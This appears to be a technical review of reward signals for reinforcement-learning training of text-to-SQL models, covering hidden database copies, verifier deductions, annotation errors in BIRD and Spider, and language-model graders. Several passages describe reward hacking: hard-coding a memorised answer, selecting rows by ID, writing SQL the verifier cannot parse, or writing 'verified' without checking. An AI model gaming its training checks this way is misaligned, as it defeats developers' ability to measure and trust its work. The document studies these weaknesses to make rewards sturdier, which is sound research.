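Rai and colleagues use a reward that tests the model's final query on hidden copies of the database. The model can explore the original, but its query must also match the reference on the copies. Some copies change the right answer, for example by adding new customers, which catches a query that only returns a memorised number. Others add rows, such as a second order from an existing customer, that leave the right answer unchanged but expose a particular mistake.

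The test set for this reward contained 1,814 faulty queries, 2,847 correct ones and 2,839 deliberate hacks. The hacks return the known answer as a constant, return nothing, or select rows by their ID numbers.

| Databases used | Faulty queries accepted | Hacks accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Original and two random hidden copies | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0% |

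Testing on a single database three times the size accepted only 7.8% of the faulty queries, fewer than testing on the hidden copies. But it accepted every hack that used a constant or an ID number, since the model can read the answer from a database of any size.

The better check did not produce a better model. Rai and colleagues trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model three times with the ordinary reward and three times with a reward based on the share of hidden copies matched. On their own test questions, the models trained with hidden copies averaged 8.4%, compared with 11.7% for the ordinary reward, but they scored 1.6 points higher on Spider. Both differences are within the variation between runs. The two rewards disagreed on only 5% to 7% of rollouts, so most of the training signal was the same.

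Hidden copies had a clearer effect in a separate experiment on 36 hard questions, where 89% of the starting model's accepted queries were coincidental matches. Under the ordinary reward, the share of rollouts that matched by coincidence rose from 58.8% to 72.9% during training. With hidden copies it stayed at about 53%. Each reward had only one run, but GRPO should produce such a rise when most of the queries it reinforces are wrong. Even here, the hidden copies did not improve accuracy on the test questions.

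### Deducting points from a refuted query

Zhu and colleagues take a milder approach and deduct 0.2 from the reward when VeriEQL refutes an accepted query:

| Execution match | VeriEQL | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not run | 0 |
| Passes | Refutes equivalence | 0.8 |
| Passes | Finds no difference, runs out of time or can't process the query | 1 |

Thinking Machines, whose training service Zhu and colleagues used, reports in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that the check adds less than 0.1% to the cost of training.

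Zhu and colleagues kept the deduction small because VeriEQL sometimes fails. But GRPO standardises the rewards, so the effect of the deduction depends on the rest of the group. Suppose three of eight rollouts are equivalent to the reference and get 1, one is refuted and gets 0.8, and four return the wrong result and get 0. The mean reward is 0.475 and the standard deviation is about 0.479, so the refuted query's standardised reward is (0.8 − 0.475) / 0.479, or +0.68. Without the deduction it would have been +1.00, so training still reinforces the wrong query, but less strongly.

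| Group of eight | Advantage if equivalent | Advantage if refuted | Advantage if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equivalent, 1 refuted, 4 wrong results | +1.10 | +0.68 | −0.99 |
| 7 equivalent, 1 refuted | +0.38 | −2.65 | None in group |
| 1 refuted, 7 wrong results | None in group | +2.65 | −0.38 |

With seven equivalent queries and one refuted query, the refuted query gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had returned the wrong result. With one refuted query and seven wrong results, the deduction has no effect, and the refuted query gets the largest possible advantage. A lone refuted query gets a negative advantage only if at least six of the other seven are equivalent to the reference. The deduction therefore has the most effect on questions the model already answers correctly almost every time, and the least on hard questions, where a coincidental match is most likely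 to be the only query that returns the right result.

The small deduction also gives less protection against VeriEQL's mistakes than it seems to. If VeriEQL wrongly refutes one of eight correct queries, that query gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the deduction. A model could also gain by writing SQL that VeriEQL can't process, which avoids the deduction. Zhu and colleagues don't report that this happened.

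### Ignoring the definitions supplied with a question

One BIRD question asks what percentage of a source's recipes are sodium-free, and the accompanying note defines sodium-free as `sodium = 0`. A model that Zhu and colleagues trained with the ordinary reward used `sodium < 5` instead, which is close to the rule for American food labels. If a database has no recipes with sodium values between 0 and 5, both conditions give the same percentage, so execution match doesn't penalize the model for ignoring the note.

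Zhu and colleagues examined 33 of this model's failures on validation questions and found that it had ignored a note in eight of them. They then changed the prompt so that the model must restate each note in writing, as a requirement for the query, by its second turn. When it submits its answer, it must also write out a check of the query against each note.

A program searches the model's text for these two passages and deducts 0.1 for each one that is missing. If the model answers on its first turn, it loses 0.1 only if both are missing, and a question without notes requires neither. These process penalties depend on the steps before the answer, so the reward is no longer purely terminal.

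The program checks only that the passages are there, so a model could write "verified" under every note without checking anything. Still, only one of 23 failures after the change came from ignoring a note. GRPO can magnify a 0.1 penalty when the other rollouts all earn the same reward, as it can with the deduction for refuted queries.

Zhu and colleagues tested the deduction and the process penalties together on two corrected versions of a 498-question sample from BIRD. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points (about 14 questions) on the version with corrected reference queries, from 88.6% to 91.4% according to Thinking Machines. It rose by 3.8 points (about 19 questions) on the version whose questions and notes were also corrected.

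The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Only the full system's prompt included an instruction to restate and check the notes, which could have helped without any penalty. The deduction for refuted queries may also have done more than the scores suggest, because Zhu and colleagues graded the test with ordinary execution match on one database, which gives no credit for avoiding a coincidental match. They don't report whether VeriEQL refuted fewer queries after the change, which would be a more direct test.

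### The reward blindness theorem

Nair and colleagues offer a general account of the mistakes that a reward can't correct, based on how far each type of error changes the average reward:

sensitivity = |average reward with the error − average reward without it|

Their reward blindness theorem covers the case where this sensitivity is zero. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO weight each rollout by its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is the overall average reward, queries with and without the error both have an average advantage of zero, so the update does not systematically discourage the error. The error can still become more or less common by chance, or because it tends to occur alongside something that does affect the reward.

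The averages cover all training questions, so a coincidence on one question doesn't make the sensitivity zero. If no customer in any training database bought two items together, a model can't learn from execution match that averaging item prices is wrong. A few customers with larger orders would provide a signal.

Nair and colleagues also predict that training removes an error at a rate proportional to the sensitivity. This can't be right in general, because the sensitivity is an absolute value, so it is also large when queries with the error score higher. For example, when the reference query wrongly omits `DISTINCT`, the sensitivity is high but training makes the error more common.

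Their main evidence is a simulation of GRPO in which each query is a pair of possible errors, one in a filter and one in a join. The join error rate starts at 20%. When the join error never affects the result, its rate is still 20% after 2,000 steps, while the filter error rate falls from 30% to 0.4%. When the join error changes the result 30% of the time, its rate falls to 5.4% after 500 steps, or to 2.1% if the reward also includes an error detector. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it assumes independent errors and involves no language model.

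The real data come from four systems that prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them trained by reinforcement learning. Nair and colleagues checked whether errors with higher sensitivity also fell more between the least and most accurate systems. The rank correlation was 0.95 across four types of error, but −0.05 after adding a fifth, incorrect use of `GROUP BY`, which had the lowest sensitivity and fell the most. They treat the comparison as descriptive because the systems also differ in design.

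Several of the errors that Nair and colleagues say execution match can't correct are in queries that return the right result. Their examples include joining a table that isn't needed, using a subquery where a simpler query would do, and writing `GROUP BY` in place of `DISTINCT`. If the shop counts its 2023 orders by joining `orders` to `customers`, the query is slower, but it returns the right number as long as every order belongs to exactly one customer. In the most accurate of the four systems, nearly half of the queries flagged for a poor join returned the correct result. Zhong and colleagues list the unnecessary join among the most common reasons that clause matching rejects a correct query. Accepting such a query is not a false positive, though a team that cares about speed or readability could reward those separately. Of the examples Nair and colleagues give, only the use of a wrong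 column that happens to hold the right value is a coincidental match.

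## Wrong reference queries and ambiguous questions

Checking a query with VeriEQL or hidden copies of the database assumes that the reference query is correct. If the annotator made a mistake in the reference, a stricter comparison more reliably rejects queries that don't repeat it.

One question in BIRD's training data asks how many of the users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes are male. Slightly shortened, the reference query is:

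`SELECT COUNT(TweetID) FROM twitter JOIN user USING (UserID) WHERE Likes > 10 AND Gender = 'Male'`

The annotator wrote 10 instead of 1,000 and counted tweets instead of users. Suppose the men in the database posted these four tweets:

| User | Likes |
|---|---|
| Dan | 1,500 |
| Dan | 2,400 |
| Eli | 60 |
| Finn | 3 |

The right answer is 1, because only Dan qualifies. The reference query returns 3, so a model that answers correctly gets no reward.

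The wrong threshold mostly just makes the question useless for training, because hardly any model would turn "over 1000" into `Likes > 10`, so all the rollouts probably fail and the group has no effect. Counting tweets instead of users does more harm, because models also omit `DISTINCT`. In the earlier group of eight that counted the shop's customers for 2023, a reference without `DISTINCT` would give the six rollouts that omit it advantages of +0.58 each and the two correct ones −1.73 each.

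### How many training references are wrong

Zhu and Choi, who added the VeriEQL deduction to the reward, built BIRD-Platinum by auditing 2,500 questions drawn at random from BIRD's training set. Each question went through up to five stages:

1. A reviewer program based on OpenAI's o3 model runs up to 30 queries on the database and reports suspected errors.
2. An expert checks the question, its notes and the reference query against a 15-point list, then reads the program's report and drafts corrections.
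3. Another expert investigates the question independently and checks the draft. If the two disagree, a third expert revises it.
4. Three experts settle any remaining conflict, and drop the question if the database can't answer it.
5. A program confirms that the corrected query returns at least one row and that its result differs from the original query's.

The experts found at least one error in 61.1% of the instances. They corrected 52.1% of the reference queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the notes, and discarded 1.5% of the instances as unanswerable. The work was hard even for experts, since 16.2% of the first-draft corrections failed verification.

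Some errors are obvious. One question asks for the five products ordered in the largest quantities, but its reference query ranks products by a stock column that the table doesn't have. Others are easy to miss. For example, a query for the range of basketball players' body mass index includes players with missing weights or heights.

The 52.1% excludes harmless differences of style, because the final test counts a correction only if it changes the result. But the figure probably includes some queries that the experts changed only because they had rewritten the question, as they did when the answer was empty. It also depends on Zhu and Choi's convention of treating a `LIMIT 1` that drops tied rows as an error. In *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) found that 18.2% of BIRD's training queries could return an arbitrary choice among tied rows,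 mostly because of `LIMIT 1`. They counted every query that a tie could affect, whether or not the data contains ties.

Of the reviewer program's flags, 90.6% were correct, but it found only 24.5% of the errors. If both rates apply to whole questions, people who checked only the flagged questions would have found errors in about 15% of all questions instead of 61%.

### Why audits of the evaluation data disagree

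Researchers have audited BIRD's evaluation data more often than its training data. Arcwise, a data company, found errors in 161 of the 498 questions in Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 263 of the same questions. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues, 2024) covers every development question about one bank's database and 20 questions about each of four other databases.

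| Audit | Questions | Any error | Reference query wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wretblad and colleagues, bank database | 106 | 49% | 21% |
| Wretblad and colleagues, four other databases | 20 each | 15% to 45% | 5% to 40% |
| Arcwise, Mini-Dev | 498 | 32.3% | Not separated |
| Jin and Zhu, Mini-Dev | 498 | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| Jin and Zhu, random development questions | 100 | 48% | 41% |
| Zhu and Choi, training set | 2,500 | 61.1% | 52.1% |

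The audits don't count the same things. Wretblad and colleagues included spelling and grammar mistakes, which made up 23 of the 72 faults they found in the bank questions. A misspelt question can confuse a model, but it doesn't make the reward wrong. Jin and Zhu counted a question as faulty if it was ambiguous, meaning that it had several reasonable readings or didn't specify what the output should look like. Ambiguity affected 78 of their 263 faulty questions.

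They also searched differently. Jin and Zhu ran the o3-based reviewer on Mini-Dev, and two people checked every question it flagged. When they found a mistake, they looked for the same mistake in other questions about that database. For example, one database keeps schools and school districts in a single table, and several reference queries about schools don't exclude the districts. Jin and Zhu also included all 161 of Arcwise's errors in their count, so it could not have been lower than Arcwise's.

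The true error rate in Mini-Dev may be even higher than 52.8%. The reviewer program found 86% of the errors on Arcwise's list, but only 24.5% of the errors in the training data, where experts had studied every question from scratch. Arcwise's list may contain the more obvious errors, in which case a full expert review of Mini-Dev would find more.

However, BIRD's developers report that human experts scored 92.96% on its hidden test set. People who answer correctly could not score that high if half the reference queries were wrong. Either the test set has far fewer errors than the training data, or the experts shared many of the annotators' habits.

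Reference errors affect some systems much more than others. Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 random BIRD development questions and retested 16 systems. The score of CHESS, which relies on prompting, rose from 62% to 81%. CHESS went from wrong to right on 12 questions where only the reference query had changed, and 11 of its original queries for those questions had already been correct. In five of the 12, the annotator had left `DISTINCT` out of a `COUNT`. The score of CodeS, which learned from BIRD's training queries, fell from 56% to 52%. On two of the questions it lost, CodeS had left out `DISTINCT` as the annotator had.

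### What wrong references do to training

Jin and Zhu released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, which Zhu and Choi used as test sets. Arcwise-Plat-SQL changes only the reference queries, while Arcwise-Plat-Full also corrects the questions and notes. For example, one original question asks about enrolment in "grades 1 through 12", and its note says this means K-12, which also includes kindergarten. The Full version asks about K-12 instead. The SQL version keeps the original question and note, so the model has to follow a mistaken note to match the reference.

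Zhu and Choi trained Kimi-K2.6 on the original BIRD data and on BIRD-Platinum. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from the scores and differences they report.

| Training data | Reward | Arcwise-Plat-SQL | Arcwise-Plat-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81% | 85% |
| Original BIRD | With deductions | 74% | 80% |
| BIRD-Platinum | Ordinary | 89% | 90% |
| BIRD-Platinum | With deductions | 91% | 94% |

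With the ordinary reward, training on BIRD-Platinum raised accuracy by 7.2 points on Arcwise-Plat-SQL and 5.0 on Arcwise-Plat-Full. Training on the original data lowered it by 7.0 and 5.0 points, even though that set has 3.8 times as many questions. The fairest comparison for the run on the original data is the last row, which also used the reward with deductions for refuted queries and for ignored notes. Those two runs differ by 17.1 and 13.9 points.

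Many systems have improved their BIRD scores by training on the original data, but most started from weaker models and were tested on data with the same kinds of error. A model that learns the annotators' habits scores higher on uncorrected questions but lower on corrected ones. Kimi-K2.6 already answered 81% of the Arcwise-Plat-SQL questions correctly, so it could learn less from the original references, and training on them could make more of its correct answers wrong.

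A model trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` properly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it. The original references often omit `DISTINCT` from a `COUNT`, as in the question about tweets, so training penalised models for correctly including it. BIRD's set comparison can't be the whole cause, since it catches a `DISTINCT` missing from a `COUNT` when the reference includes one.

Some of the gain from BIRD-Platinum may come from learning its correctors' habits, since largely the same people corrected the training set and the test sets, and they probably treated ties, duplicates and missing values in similar ways. To check whether the benefit carries over, Zhu and Choi trained another model, Qwen3-235B, on each dataset with the ordinary reward and tested it on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark by other annotators. Training on BIRD-Platinum gave scores 11.8 points higher on its SQLite questions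 and 14.0 points higher on its questions for Snowflake, a commercial database system.

Jin and Zhu found errors in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0 Snowflake questions that have public reference queries. But training on BIRD-Platinum is unlikely to have taught the model to reproduce these errors, which a different team made, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

### The dispute over noisy labels

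These losses seem to conflict with studies that found reinforcement learning robust to wrong labels. In one, by Shao and colleagues, a math model trained entirely on answers marked incorrect came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe another, by Lv and colleagues, that reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions. The model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, compared with 75.9% without the reversals.

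Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, read 20 of the answers that Shao and colleagues had marked incorrect and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one reference answer. In other cases, the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form of the reference answer.

Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set. They used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, and a rule-based checker and a GPT-5 judge to look for matches among the "incorrect" answers. This removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems. They inspected 100 of the judge's final decisions and found no mistakes.

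Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers with GRPO. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. They also mixed correct and wrong labels in equal parts and tried five algorithms meant to make training more stable or more tolerant of noise. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels.

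Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings "invalid", which is too strong. The mislabelled answers had made training on wrong labels look better than it was, but accuracy fell gradually as the share of wrong labels grew, with a loss of only about 1.5 points at 10%. They object to Lv and colleagues' work for a different reason, which is that it uses random reversals, and these don't resemble the errors of a fixed check.

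To measure the effect of real annotation errors, Zhu and Kang drew 600 questions from BIRD's training set and corrected the 372 that had errors. They trained five models on the original and corrected versions:

- Qwen3-32B
- Llama-3.3-70B
- GPT-OSS-120B
- Qwen3-235B
- DeepSeek-V3.1

All the runs used 16 rollouts per question, ten passes through the data and the same reward: 1 for a matching result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a missing answer. Zhu and Kang tested the models on Arcwise's corrected version of Mini-Dev. Every model did 5.7 to 12.1 points worse after training on the original data.

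This comparison is cleaner than the one with Kimi-K2.6 because both versions come from the same sample of questions and use the same reward. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the reference queries, since the corrections also covered questions and notes.

Zhu and Kang also tried an algorithm that adjusts rewards for a known rate of wrong labels, which they set to 62%. Training with it still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than training on the corrected data. The algorithm assumes that errors occur independently, but a wrong reference affects every rollout for its question in the same way.

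The type of error probably explains much of the disagreement. When Lv and colleagues reversed a question's reward, any wrong answer could earn the reward, so training did not consistently favour one mistake. BIRD's annotators repeat certain mistakes across many questions, and models can learn those mistakes. The wrong answers in the mathematics experiment were also easy to learn because the model itself had produced them. The model's average reward was 149% higher with those labels than with correct ones.

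Tolerance of wrong labels also depends on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, gave wrong labels to as many as 90% of the training questions. Qwen models tolerated this well in mathematics and science, which their earlier training had covered heavily. Qwen's results on graph puzzles and Llama's results in mathematics got worse once half of the labels were wrong.

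The Llama models' training reward looked much the same at every noise level, probably because the models memorised the labels. A rising reward is therefore no evidence that the reference queries are right. BIRD's error rate of about 60% is above the level at which those models got worse.

The evidence on SQL comes mainly from one research group, whose members wrote the noise study, the audit by Jin and Zhu, and the work on BIRD-Platinum. The losses are unlikely to be due to chance because they appear across five models, but a replication using another team's corrections would show how much the results depend on this group's conventions.

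### Questions with more than one right answer

Correcting the reference doesn't help if the question has several reasonable answers. Zhu and Choi examined 64 questions that Kimi-K2.6 still failed after training on BIRD-Platinum with the full reward, taking the model's most common failing query for each. They judged that 44 of the 64 queries (69%) followed a valid reading of the question that differed from the reference's. The other 20 were real mistakes, usually a missing filter that the database required.

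| What the question leaves open | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the output | 20 | A lap time can be text or a number of milliseconds |
| Which rows to include or combine | 15 | "Single-bonded molecules" can have only single bonds, or at least one |
| Which column or value to use | 9 | "Fresno schools" can be in the city or the county |

Two of the researchers made these judgements about their own model, so 69% may be too high. Giving a ratio as a fraction instead of a percentage seems a fair alternative, but other cases are harder to judge.

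Rewriting the questions removed little of the ambiguity. Arcwise-Plat-SQL, which keeps the original wording, had 24 such failures, and Arcwise-Plat-Full, which has corrected questions, had 20. People who already know what a question is supposed to mean may not notice its other readings.

Spider has the same problem as BIRD. Pourreza and Rafiei reviewed the queries from two leading systems that were marked wrong on Spider's development set. They judged 25% of one system's rejected queries and 87% of the other's to be correct. They also found that 33% of the reference queries for those questions were wrong. One question asks for the names of car makers, and the database has both a short name, such as "Ford", and a full name, such as "Ford Motor Company". The reference uses the short name, so a query that returns the full name fails.

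When a question is ambiguous, training against a single reference query rewards only one reading. Suppose five of eight rollouts look for Fresno schools by city and three by county, and the reference uses the county. The county rollouts get an advantage of +1.29 and the city rollouts get −0.77, though all eight are reasonable. If the annotators always mean the county, the model learns a convention that could be useful for that database. If they sometimes mean the city, the model can't learn a general rule and may memorise individual questions instead. Asking the user which they meant would often be best, but a rollout that ends with a question returns no result and gets 0.

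When a question has one reasonable reading and specifies its output, such as "How many orders came in during 2023?", a single reference can settle whether a query is right. But "Who is the biggest customer?" is ambiguous, so its reference can show only whether the model chose the same reading as the annotator.

Teams can rewrite ambiguous training questions, as Zhu and Choi did, but the model then gets less practice with the vague questions people ask. Loosening the comparison is riskier because, as Renggli and colleagues point out, a looser rule usually applies to every question, so it also accepts wrong answers to clear ones. They suggest adding alternative reference queries instead, and Pourreza and Rafiei make a similar proposal.

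With several reference queries, the check could accept either Ben or Chloe as the shop's biggest customer of 2023 and still reject Ana. But annotators would have to write a query for every reasonable reading of the question, and the check would reject valid answers based on any reading they missed. Each extra accepted result also gives a wrong query another chance to match by coincidence.

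## Using a language model to grade SQL and table answers

A person who knows the shop would accept either Ben or Chloe as its biggest customer without a list of approved queries. A model-based grader is meant to reproduce that kind of judgement. A developer writes a prompt containing the model's output and any other information needed for grading, and a second language model returns a verdict or a score.

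### What the grader sees and what it returns

Suppose the question is "Which customers ordered in 2023?" and the reference query is:

`SELECT DISTINCT customer_id FROM orders WHERE year = 2023`

The model being graded also counts each customer's orders:

`SELECT customer_id, COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE year = 2023 GROUP BY customer_id`

Both queries return customers 8 and 9, but the second adds a column with their order counts, 3 and 1. Execution match rejects the second query, although most people would accept its answer.

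Some graders compare the two queries. *LLM-SQL-Solver* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both queries and the schema, and asked either whether the queries were semantically equivalent or whether they were "pragmatically" equivalent, meaning they give the user the same useful information. The grader in *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) receives only the two results. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examines a grader that has no reference. Other graders return a quality class or a score instead of a verdict. The last column of the table gives the outcome each grader's instructions imply for the extra column.

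| Grader | What it sees | What it returns | Query with the extra column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, semantic | Both queries, schema | Equivalent or not | Not equivalent |
| Zhao and colleagues, pragmatic | Both queries, schema | Equivalent or not | Equivalent |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Both results | One of six codes | "Partial match", which counts as correct |
| Liu and colleagues | Question, schema, query, first ten rows of its result | Faithful, minor issue or unfaithful | Faithful or minor issue, which both count as correct |
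| *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* | Question, query | Score from 0 to 100 | 80 or 100, if the grader is confident |
| *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* | Several queries, reference query | One of five classes | No class clearly fits |
| Pourreza and colleagues | Question, notes, both queries | Score from 0 to 2 | Below 2 |

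Pourreza and colleagues tell their grader that a query should select only the columns the question mentions, so it deducts points for the extra column. The "partial match" code is too lenient instead. It would accept the extra column, but also the hedged answer from earlier, where a model returned two possible customer counts, 4 and 2.

### Judging whether two queries are equivalent

When Zhao and colleagues asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the models often detected only that two queries looked alike. A prompt called Miniature & Mull worked better. It tells the grader to invent a small database, work out what both queries return on it, then change some rows and look for a difference. Like VeriEQL, the grader searches for a counterexample, but it has to make up the data and predict the results without running the queries.

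The test used 232 pairs of equivalent queries from a query-optimization test suite and 180 non-equivalent pairs from Spider. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly judged 84% of the equivalent pairs and 86% of the non-equivalent pairs. GPT-3.5 did about as well on the equivalent pairs but correctly judged only 67% of the non-equivalent ones. It often ignored duplicate rows, and sometimes got the query results wrong on the database it had generated.

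All 180 non-equivalent pairs return different results on Spider's own databases, so running the queries would have caught every one, while GPT-4o missed about 14%. The test therefore includes no non-equivalent pairs that happen to return the same results, which is where reading a query's logic could add the most to running it.

At least three experts voted on whether each of 70 pairs was pragmatically equivalent. Execution match agreed with the majority on 40% of the pairs, and GPT-4o agreed on 78.6% when its prompt included five examples. But Zhao and colleagues drew the pairs from cases where a model's verdict and execution match disagreed, so 40% is a poor estimate of how often execution match would agree with experts on ordinary queries. One of the five examples also treats a player's country of birth and city of birth as equivalent columns because both give a birthplace, and a reward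 based on that judgment would teach a model that either column is acceptable.

*Taming SQL Complexity* tests a similar grader, based on GPT-4, on a business database. People labelled 77 pairs, of which 56 were equivalent. The grader was right 95% of the time when it called a pair equivalent, but only 64% of the time when it called a pair non-equivalent. These percentages account for only 58 pairs (the grader accepted 42 of 47 equivalent pairs and 2 of 11 non-equivalent ones), so 19 pairs seem to be missing from the calculation. After further tuning, the grader got every pair in this set right, but the tuning used failures from the same work, so this result isn't independent evidence.

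A second test used 160 synthetic pairs, half of them equivalent. Using the Miniature & Mull prompt and a step that rewrites subqueries as joins raised the share of equivalent pairs accepted from 61% to 95%. It also raised the share of non-equivalent pairs accepted from 10% to 16%.

### Grading without a reference

Grading without a reference avoids the annotator's mistakes, and it can be used on questions from real users, which have no reference query. But the grader has to work out what a correct query would look like.

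Liu and colleagues studied GPT-4o mini as a grader of generated questions and queries about a telecom company's customers. Two of the researchers labelled 234 question-query pairs, most of which the grader had flagged as wrong. It had rejected 77% of the 192 correct queries. About two-thirds of those mistakes involved one column, which uses the codes A to E and z. When E or z appeared in the result, the grader treated only A to D as valid and rejected the query for not excluding the others, although the question didn't require that.

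Hiding the result from the grader sharply reduced the share of correct queries it rejected, to 7%, but raised the share of wrong queries it accepted from 14% to 60%. Three other prompts had much the same effect, so changing the prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

Changing the model helped more. Liu and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a grader agrees with people only as often as expected by chance and 1 when it always agrees.

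| Grader | 234 mostly disputed pairs | 200 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The two best models agreed almost perfectly with people on routine queries. But all of these queries concern one table and had already passed a filter that compares several models' answers.

Pei and colleagues use a reference, but only to challenge a verdict that the grader has already reached. Their grader, also called ROSE, works in three steps:

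1. Reject any query that fails to run.
2. If the result differs from the reference result, have a model judge the query from the question and the database alone, and reject it if the model finds it wrong.
3. Show a model both queries and ask it to argue against accepting. It can uphold the query, reject it, label the reference as wrong or label the question as ambiguous.

A query whose result matches the reference skips the second step but still faces the third, which is meant to catch coincidental matches.

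They tested ROSE on 585 queries from Spider and BIRD for which two experts had given the same verdict. They also tested the grader from *LLM-SQL-Solver* and FLEX, a grader by Kim and colleagues that is given the question, both queries and their context. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.12 for *LLM-SQL-Solver*, 0.57 for FLEX and 0.80 for ROSE. Without the challenge from the reference, ROSE's kappa was 0.61.

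The accuracy and F1 scores that Pei and colleagues report imply the following counts. Experts judged 426 of the queries correct and 159 wrong. Showing ROSE the reference reduced the number of wrong queries it accepted from 59 to 9, and the number of correct queries it accepted from 400 to 387. It therefore seems worth showing the grader a reference even when some references are wrong, as long as the grader can overrule it.

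Execution match accepted 171 of the correct queries and 3 of the wrong ones, whose results matched by coincidence. Its recall of 40% isn't typical, because the sample contains far more mismatches than these systems normally produce. Three coincidental matches are also too few to measure how well any grader catches them.

Other reported agreement rates exclude the difficult cases. In *SQL-Exchange* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with people on whether a query fits its question in 85% of 134 cases, counting only those where at least two of three annotators agreed. In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026), model graders chose the same system as experts in 83% of cases, counting only those where the experts had a clear preference.

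### Why high agreement can hide low precision

Bogdanov and colleagues report the highest agreement, with their GPT-4o grader matching human reviewers on 98% of 106 questions about finance and 129 about football. The grader's task was easy, since it only had to compare two results, and a program could have done most of that. The reviewers saw the grader's labels and marked the ones they disagreed with, which probably produces more agreement than labelling without seeing them. They were checking whether the result contained the reference's values, which doesn't establish that the query was right.

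High agreement is also easier to reach when most queries are correct. In the mostly disputed sample from Liu and colleagues, 82% of the queries were correct, so a grader that accepted everything would have agreed with people 82% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with people on 90% of the queries and had a precision of 92%, but it accepted 36% of the wrong queries. Only 42 queries were wrong, so these errors had little effect on either figure.

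In training, fewer queries may be correct because the model is weak or the questions are hard. The next table gives each grader's precision, calculated with the formula at the start, first for the share of correct queries in the grader's own test and then for a share of 20%.

| Grader | Recall | Wrong queries accepted | Precision in the test | Precision if 20% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 84% | 14% | 89% | 60% |
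| *Taming SQL Complexity*, GPT-4 | 89% | 18% | 95% | 55% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini | 95% | 36% | 92% | 40% |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, GPT-4o | 100% | 5% | 98% | 83% |
| FLEX, o3 | 72% | 3% | 99% | 88% |
| ROSE without the reference, o3 | 94% | 37% | 87% | 39% |
| ROSE, o3 | 91% | 6% | 98% | 80% |

Precision falls the most for the two graders that see no reference. With either one, a training run with 20% correct rollouts would reward more wrong queries than right ones. The calculation assumes that error rates stay the same when the share of correct queries changes, which is only roughly true. Some of the rates are also based on very few wrong queries, such as the 18% for *Taming SQL Complexity*, which is 2 out of 11. The tests use different queries and standards, so the table can't be used to rank the graders.

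### What a model can credit and what it misses

A model grader can ignore harmless differences that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a date in another format or a ratio given as a percentage. It can also accept a reasonable reading of the question that the annotator didn't choose. Pei and colleagues rescored 19 systems on BIRD's Mini-Dev questions with ROSE, which uses o3 as the grader. GPT-5 scored 55.7% by execution match and 88.9% by ROSE, while CodeS, which was trained on BIRD's training queries, scored 50.8% and 49.0%. GPT-5 probably scored higher by ROSE because it writes many good queries that don't follow the annotators' conventions. But o3 and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, so o3 may share some of GPT-5's tendencies and score its queries too high.

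When graders score quality, a model's query can score higher than the reference. In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, graders gave generated queries an average of 9.00 out of 10 on open-ended questions, compared with 8.85 for human-written references. On questions with one clear answer, the references averaged 8.50 and the generated queries 7.55. A score like 7.55 is hard to use as a reward on these questions, because a query that returns the wrong number is wrong, not partly right.

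Rules do worst on free text. A model should be able to tell when a fluent sentence about a table contains the wrong number, but none of these studies measures how reliably graders do this. Their agreement figures cover only queries and query results.

Graders that don't see the data miss errors that depend on how it is stored. The telecom table that Liu and colleagues used stores true and false as text. A filter such as `is_member = 1` looks right but returns nothing on a column like that. Running the query reveals the mistake. Showing the grader the result would also help, although seeing the result rows led GPT-4o mini to invent a rule about valid codes.

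Joins and groups can hide errors that are hard to see by reading. Suppose the shop asks which customers placed fewer than two orders in 2023, and a model writes:

`SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE year = 2023 GROUP BY customer_id HAVING COUNT(*) < 2`

This returns only Chloe. Ana belongs in the answer because she placed no orders that year, but the query omits her because she has no 2023 rows to group. Zhao and colleagues describe a well-known error of this kind, the COUNT bug, which experienced engineers overlooked but ChatGPT spotted when asked. But they also argue that the two queries in that example are pragmatically equivalent, so a grader following their looser standard would be right to accept the faulty one.

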